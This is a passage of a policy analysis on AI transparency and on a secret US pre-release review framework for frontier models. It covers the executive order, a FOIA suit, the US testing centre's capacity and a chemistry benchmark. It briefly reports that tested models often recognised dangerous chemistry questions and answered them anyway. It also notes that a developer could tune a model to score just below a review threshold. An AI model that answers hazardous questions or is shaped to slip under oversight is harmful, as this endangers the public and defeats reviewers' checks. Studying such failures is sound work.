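Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, because of their agreements with the American institute. Google did not, although Nolan and Kahn report that it had already given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. This follows from the scoring method, which gives a company that briefs officials without disclosing it publicly the same zero as one that tells them nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared. They suggest that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making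 a promise, on what they did to keep it. A company could do that without revealing the content of any briefing.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers more topics, from a model's training data to its effects on users. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. They then gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

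| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

Scores fell sharply after 2024, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 edition added and removed indicators, included companies that had never taken part, and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the standard for several indicators. Some of the decline is still real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, and in 2025 it stopped doing so. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Google's by 6, though the new indicators probably account for part of each drop.

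Wan and colleagues found that most companies report testing their models for risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers.

The index contains some evidence that outside scrutiny changes what companies reveal. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of nearly 17 of the 100 indicators. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 released new information. The researchers did not measure whether any company trained or tested its models more safely as a result. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that the gains in disclosure may not last without continued pressure.

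The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited five large developers, including Google DeepMind, with publishing fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Publication in China

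Chinese developers publish far less. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to the Indian Express. The firm found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). In nine cases (1.1% of all 857), the result was available at or before launch. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

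The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. With the 31, that accounts for 844 of the 857, and the article does not explain the other 13. It also gives no matching count for American companies, so readers cannot tell from the 3.6% how large the gap between the two countries is. The percentage may also make Chinese developers look worse than they are if many of the releases were minor variants that nobody would expect to have their own reports. That problem does not affect the firm's other finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

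A lack of published results does not prove that no tests were done. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by the institute that found high risks, but most of the results were published without the models' names. Such results may help a legislator by showing that some models are dangerous, but a customer can't use them to choose a safer one.

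### What published inspections did elsewhere

There is little evidence on whether publication makes AI products safer, because the record is short and there is no comparison group. Better evidence comes from two American public health disclosure rules, which covered businesses that officials already inspected or regulated. Each rule made the results easier for ordinary people to see.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was a standard example of disclosure that works.

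The result on illness has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. The higher scores are weak evidence too, because inspectors may mark more generously once a bad grade drives customers away.

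Drinking water provides stronger evidence for publication. From the late 1990s, federal law required American water suppliers to produce an annual report for customers that listed any violations of safety standards. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). Among suppliers that had to mail the report, they estimated that the rule reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Regulators already received the violation records, so the main change was that customers got them as well. Most households can't switch to another water company, so the improvement probably came from embarrassment and local politics.

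The law defined a violation for water reports, and every supplier had to test for the same contaminants, whereas Google chose its own tests, set its own alert thresholds and decided when to publish its model cards. The water study is therefore better evidence for publishing results against common standards than for model cards in their present form.

None of these studies measured public trust directly. The restaurant study comes closest, because the county inspected kitchens both before and after grades were posted, and customers responded once they could see the results. But choosing a cleaner restaurant is different from trusting an AI company. To separate the effects of publication and government testing on trust, researchers could describe the same model to four groups. One would read the developer's results, another would learn only that a government institute had tested the model,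 a third would get both, and the last would get neither.

The parliamentarians' letter is weak evidence on the question because PauseAI volunteers had emailed legislators asking them to sign it. But its signatories did not treat government testing as a substitute for publication. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights, said that people needed to know who had tested a model and when, and to have faith in the process.

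## The unpublished United States framework for pre-release review

The United States government now reviews new models under a framework that the public cannot read. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write it. They finished on 31 July, and the White House has shown it only to companies it chose. By contrast, when Google was slow to tell the public about Gemini 2.5 Pro, anyone could read its promises and compare them with what it did.

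### How the order took shape

The administration had resisted most AI regulation until developers built models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. A legal commentary on Mondaq names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that changed the administration's thinking. In early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting every new model before release.

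The plan soon became milder. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a voluntary scheme under which developers would tell the government about new releases. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* reports that Trump then called off the signing of an early version when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation. The May draft gave officials 90 days to review a model and the final order gives them 30, according to a June news report, *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

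### What the order provides

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The process measures how good a model is at hacking and sets the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. These officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its model's results without learning the threshold.

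The framework has to let a developer do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

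The 30 days in the order run before the release to trusted partners, though news coverage often describes them as the period before public release. The order does not limit how long trusted partners may have the model before everyone else.

While officials have the model, they must meet "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure, which protect the company's secrets. The order does not require anyone to publish the results, reveal that a review took place, or fix the problems reviewers find.

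Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a developer that skips the review breaks no rule, and officials who find a dangerous flaw cannot use the order to block a release. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, suggests that companies may join anyway to influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies.

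### How voluntary it is

Companies soon had another reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, the bureau first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners that officials had vetted.

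The bureau used its export-control powers, which the clause against licensing did not restrict. There is no evidence that it acted because Anthropic had refused a review. Still, any company deciding whether to voluntarily submit a model for review knew that the government could take one off the market in an afternoon.

Reviews were already routine by the time officials finished the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

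### GOLD EAGLE and the law behind it

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary partnership with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants do not get in each other's way, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps distribute patches, starting with the most urgent.

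Secrecy has its clearest purpose in the clearinghouse, which handles flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The clearinghouse could also take responsibility for using the head start that defenders get, which no office otherwise has. But the danger of unpatched flaws doesn't explain why the government has also kept quiet about which companies take part, on what terms and under what legal authority.

GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical information about cyber threats with the government or one another, and it exempts what they share with the government from FOIA. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official admitting that if Congress does not renew the Act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

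The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it about six weeks later and has since passed short extensions, the latest to 30 September 2026. On 8 August the Senate passed a temporary spending bill that would extend the Act to 11 December. The House had passed a version without the extension, though Protect Democracy expected the House to accept the Senate's bill in early September. The House also put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for renewal, has said he won't let a renewal advance without unrelated policy changes.

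If the Act lapsed, its protections would still cover information that companies shared while it was in force, but the lapse would discourage new reports. Companies would be in the same position as the firm in the earlier example, whose private channel might leak, and some would probably wait to report.

### What people say is in the framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An unnamed official said that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials briefed a group that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials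 also told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

People who attended or heard about the briefings have described some of the terms to reporters, mostly anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August has the fullest account:

- The framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It contains no clear definition of either condition.
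- It does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once developers have released them.
- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

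If these accounts are right, the scope has changed since June. The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability, whether it is open or closed. The reported definition adds other national security risks and excludes open models. A freely downloadable model that is excellent at hacking could therefore meet the order's definition and still not be reviewed. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they might extend the framework to open models.

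Limits on employees' use of a model would be the most important of the reported terms, because outsiders see so little of internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reads the provision as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts internal use during the review, which few existing rules do, but nobody outside the process can confirm that reading.

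Even the companies involved may not have a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that they had commented on a draft but were essentially relying on memory for what the framework requires. It also reports that companies have no process under the framework for publicly reporting harm that an advanced model causes before its release.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed identical requests under the Freedom of Information Act with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) requests the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, and records naming the companies involved in each and the legal authority for each. It also requests fast processing, which the law grants when a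 group that mainly informs the public shows an urgent public need for the information.

The agencies had ten days to decide whether to expedite the group's request. The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 working days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to submit the request another way, and the other two agencies didn't reply in time.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in federal court in Washington, D.C., and asked for a preliminary injunction (an order issued before the court decides the case) requiring the agencies to release the records by 30 September. It argued that the records would be of little use after that date, because by then Congress would have to decide on the 2015 Act, California's legislature would have finished its session, and more models would have gone through the review.

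That same month the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It stopped seeking records naming the AI developers that take part in the review and asked instead for documents identifying the trusted partners.

On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI disputes, summarises the index that the office sent with its letter. FOIA plaintiffs normally receive such an index so that they can contest each refusal.

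| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

### How strong the exemptions are

The government claims under Exemption 1, which covers classified records, that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". But Trump's order called for classifying only the benchmarking process, and the official quoted in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, as the rules President Obama issued in 2009 let senior officials classify a document even after someone has requested it. A judge would probably want to know when they did so.

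Exemption 3 applies only if a separate law protects the information from disclosure, and the government relies on the 2015 Act. The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as the signature of a piece of malware. Rules that the government wrote itself seem unlikely to qualify, and a list of approved customers does not obviously qualify either.

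Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, fits the emails much better. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted, and companies usually keep such lists private. The argument is weaker for any partner that has already announced its early access.

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents, including legal advice and the discussions that lead up to a decision. It fits the draft order well, but the framework is a harder case because courts have held that an agency can't use the protection for internal discussion to hide a policy it applies. The government also claims the president's privilege over communications with his advisers, which can cover final documents. But officials had already presented the framework to companies with their own interests, which makes it harder to call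 internal.

The government also claims that it can't separate out any part of the records for release. If the case continues, the judge can read all 60 pages in private to check this and the government's other claims. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its article on 6 November.

### What the index gives away

The index contains more information about the framework than the White House had disclosed. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for precise definitions and is consistent with reports that it has none.

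The emails show that by 25 June, five weeks before it finished the framework, the government had begun telling developers which partners it had cleared. The last email is dated 17 September. Since the names came from customer lists, officials were apparently deciding case by case which customers could use an unreleased commercial product, though the order had described a joint selection. Outsiders cannot tell how many partners the 28 records name or whether officials ever rejected one.

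The government identified only one record on its legal authority, the draft order written nine days before Trump signed the final version. A voluntary scheme may need little authority, because a company can agree to show its model to anyone. But officials need more justification to effectively decide which customers get a product than to look at it.

The index contains no terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps the government never wrote any down, or perhaps an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue has them.

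### The case for secrecy

The White House has explained little in public, and it did not answer repeated requests for comment from CBS News for *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its reasons for not publishing the framework therefore have to be inferred mainly from the order and the October letter. The order is meant to protect American computer networks from models that are good at hacking, and some of the framework's details would help an attacker.

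The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmarking process. A hostile government that knew the tests and the threshold would learn which kinds of attack American officials worry about most. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, because each partner has a powerful hacking tool before the public does, and spies could use a list of partners to decide where to look for a copy. If publication made partners targets, some organisations might refuse early access, leaving their networks weaker. This argument applies much less to the standards that officials use to choose partners.

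Neither argument covers the general procedure, such as who runs the review or what happens if officials and the company disagree. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted these details could probably get them from someone at one of the companies, so secrecy mainly keeps them from the American public. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the European Union, by contrast, publishes its criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

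### What the critics want

Protect Democracy's main worry is favouritism. It argues that officials are deciding which companies may release products and which customers get them, without published criteria or a law from Congress. Its request cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. On the group's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology. Protect Democracy hasn't shown that a donation or a grudge affected any review, but it argues that nobody could find out if one had.

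The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Washington think tank that had criticised Google's model card, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the Center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Other critics disagree about what the rules should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, says a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews, "where it can be seen and questioned". Publishing the framework would help each of them argue for the rules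 they want.

The industry's complaints come mostly from companies that weren't at the briefing. Nolan reports that smaller developers and those that release open models fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Semafor reports that companies that missed the briefing might also decline the review because they don't know what it involves. The government would then see fewer models. American allies are equally uninformed. Axios could not establish in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

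The large developers have said much less. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, for review. He called the process "productive" and said that working closely with safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. His comments confirmed that a review had happened, but not how long it lasted, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything. A company also has little reason to criticise officials who may review its next model.

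### Can anyone tell whether the review works?

Suppose developers submit 100 models and 10 of them have a serious flaw. A careful review finds 8 of the 10, the developers fix those, and 2 flawed models reach the public. A careless review finds none, so all 10 reach the public. The two reviews look the same from outside, because in both cases the developers submit 100 models and then release them.

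The public doesn't know how many models developers have submitted, since neither the companies nor the government has to disclose that a review took place. A released model may have passed review, fallen below the threshold, or never gone to the government. Because the rules on what a developer may reveal are also secret, customers cannot reasonably hold its silence against it.

A congressional committee could still demand the framework and test results, because FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. The US testing centre used to publish some of its evaluations, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had stopped.

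The government could also make the review easier to judge without helping attackers. It could publish the number of models submitted and designated each quarter, the average length of a review, and how often developers made changes as a result. It could release the criteria for trusted partners without naming them. Britain's AISI published more than this about Claude Mythos Preview, including the model's score and much of the method.

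The administration has been more open about its other voluntary arrangement with AI companies, a White House accord on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration announced dates for several of the commitments. The six signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor and announce how they will implement their internal controls, so anyone can check in January whether they made those announcements.

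## The US testing centre and the capacity of governments to use what they are told

The Commerce Department's testing centre is the main US government body that tests AI models before release. Outsiders can examine it, although they can't read the rules of the American review. The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has a small budget, no permanent director and no power over the companies whose models it tests.

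Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term "absorptive capacity" in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, so a company that does its own research gets more out of other people's. The same is probably true of a government office that receives a developer's test results. Staff who have run similar tests may notice a missing experiment or a task that was too easy, while those who haven't will mostly have to accept the developer's summary.

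### Budget and directors

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million federal loan that the centre is spending over two years.

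AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the US centre's budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios roughly agree if only Transformer counted the loan, and they imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

Legislators from both parties want to spend more on the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to write it into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, which Transformer describes as the ceiling set by House appropriators. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

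The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the job in April 2026, and the White House asked him to resign four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. Chris Fall, an official from the first Trump administration, replaced him and resigned in July. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start.

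Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November.

### What the centre published before and after June

Until June 2026 CAISI regularly published evaluations of Chinese models. It reported on models from DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

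In early June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out President Trump's executive order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. In May, officials had also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

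Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that public findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese platforms, and asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

The centre published at least twice after the June instruction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, came out on 8 July. Later that month the centre and its British counterpart released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AP's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research therefore needs qualifying. Officials may have meant the instruction mainly for American models, or they may have made exceptions. The White House did not answer AP's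 specific questions about the centre.

In August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had removed the two directors, taken down the testing agreements and blocked the reports, and set a deadline of 1 September. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study them and publish "as appropriate".

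The centre's reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. The centre found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the Kimi K3 study, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, and neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved any. Readers can conclude that the leading American models are better at hacking, but such comparisons do not replace a full report on an American model.

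Under its first name, the centre did publish full reports on American models. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The evaluations from 2025 and 2026 described above are all of Chinese models.

Access may explain part of the difference. Anyone can test a Chinese model whose weights are free to download, but the centre sees unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, and a company might abandon its agreement after an embarrassing report. However, AISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and it still published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

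### What an office needs to use a confidential report

The centre's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer says that many people rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But it has few scientists and engineers, and Kratsios told Congress that the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty".

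The centre's smaller staff may already be affecting what it finds. In the cards for GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from the American centre. This is weak evidence, because companies choose what to put in their cards and the centre may have unpublished findings.

Testers also need computing power, and time to study what a model did. AISI's limits let Claude Mythos Preview use up to a billion tokens over its ten attempts at the simulated attack. Much of that was probably text the model reread, but if even a hundredth was new, staff would have about 7.5 million words to check. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that testers who look only at the final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way.

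CAISI's computing power is unknown. Some legislators have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

Developers will be reluctant to confide in an office that leaks, and stolen test results could help an attacker. The NSA has long experience of keeping such material safe. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations can't replace government reviews, partly because they lack security clearances. But tight security also shuts out people who could help interpret a result. As a civilian agency, the centre could share its findings with other researchers. Analysts told the Journal that this sharing would probably end if security agencies took more control.

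An office with good testers may still need the legal power to demand more information. If a tester suspects that a developer left out an important experiment, CAISI can only ask for it, and neither developers nor other federal agencies have to follow its advice. Under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, developers would have to let the NSA examine each covered model and tell the agency how they had trained it, how they had tested its safety and how they planned to deploy it. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

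Under the bill, the government would have 30 days for each review and could take another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but a shortage of testers would allow models to be released without a completed review. If five models arrived at once and the staff could finish only one review a month, three could be released this way.

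The findings also have to influence whoever makes the decision. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology a few days before the government forced the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials after the White House intervened. Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a struggle among officials and business leaders with influence over the president, and that the evaluations had little effect. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has better connections. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks.

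The centre also loses knowledge when its staff leave. A developer that explained a weakness in its safeguards to Fall in June would have been dealing with a different director by August. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because its staff no longer recognise which developments matter. The same could happen to a testing office after several departures. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish and its jobs more secure, which might persuade some experts to stay.

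### Four recipients compared

Governments have chosen very different bodies to receive information about frontier models. The table includes the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models sold in Europe, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the state law SB 53.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Total unknown; less than a third of AISI's (Transformer, July 2026) | $10 million a year (AP, November 2026); about $15 million this year with the loan (Transformer, July 2026) | None; it tests by voluntary agreement |
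| AISI | Total unknown; more than three times CAISSI's (Transformer, July 2026) | About $80 million a year, calculated from AP's ratio (November 2026) | None; it tests by voluntary agreement |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | It can request documents and evaluate models, and the European Commission can impose fines (EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026) |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Unknown for AI work | Unknown for AI work | Developers must report critical safety incidents to it; the state's attorney general enforces the law (SB 53, in force since January 2026) |

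A figure may be unknown without being secret. Total staff numbers could also mislead, because the relevant number is how many people can assess a technical report on a frontier model. California's office, for example, spends most of its effort on wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters.

AISI has the strongest public record of finding flaws in models, but it can't compel a developer to do anything. The European Union has the strongest legal powers, which are useful only if the AI Office has staff who know what to ask for. A government that can fund only one, testers or legal powers, should probably start with testers, because companies have often given AISI access voluntarily, and a legal right to documents is of little use to an office that can't understand them.

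### How a weak recipient can do harm

Some critics think that giving information to a weak office is worse than giving it to nobody, because people assume that someone competent has checked it. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them seriously flawed, a hospital that believes a careful review catches eight of the ten would estimate a 2% risk of buying a flawed one. If the review is careless and catches none, the risk is still 10%.

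Suppose a hospital pays for its own security tests only when it thinks the risk is above 5%. Without a government review, it would pay for them. Because it trusts a careless government review, it thinks the risk is lower than that and skips the tests, so it ends up less safe than if the government had never tested anything.

A developer may also feel that a private briefing has fulfilled its duty to the public, and so withhold a result it would otherwise have published. Legislators who hear that the government already reviews new models may see less need for a law.

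But the argument works only if people are reassured, and nobody has measured whether they are. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved, which suggests that reviews have some influence. However, many customers will never hear of a review, because nobody has to announce it, so it can't falsely reassure them. Officials and legislators know that the system exists, so they are more likely to be misled than most customers.

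Publishing results would reduce the danger, because people could judge how careful the tests were. AP compares AI testing with the crash tests of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which shares its data with the public and sets national standards. Car buyers can see the results themselves, so they don't have to trust that a regulator received a confidential report from the manufacturer.

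### How the channel could strengthen the office

The usual remedy for a weak office is to strengthen it, and the office can't get much practice at testing new models without access to them. In February 2025 the centre signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. In October 2026 Scale released the first product of that agreement, a chemistry test called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and Scale supplied much of the test-writing expertise.

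DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm, such as how to make a particular molecule. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. The models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

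Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. This is a good argument for some secrecy in testing. The public can still learn how the test works and how models scored on average.

The partnership is encouraging, but it took 20 months to produce one test in one subject, and developers released several generations of models in that time. Much of the skill also belongs to the company, so the government would lose it if the agreement ended. Scale offers to repeat the exercise for any subject the government cares about, but its head of policy says that officials must still analyse the results and make the decisions. That work requires government experts, whom the centre has trouble hiring.

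Some supporters of the administration's approach hope that moving closer to the White House will solve the centre's other problems. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on a report by The Information, said in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

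The plan could get the centre's findings to decision-makers, which apparently didn't happen in June. Some people told AP that it could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios has said publicly that the centre could use more resources, and he will be better placed to argue for them if its senior staff work for him.

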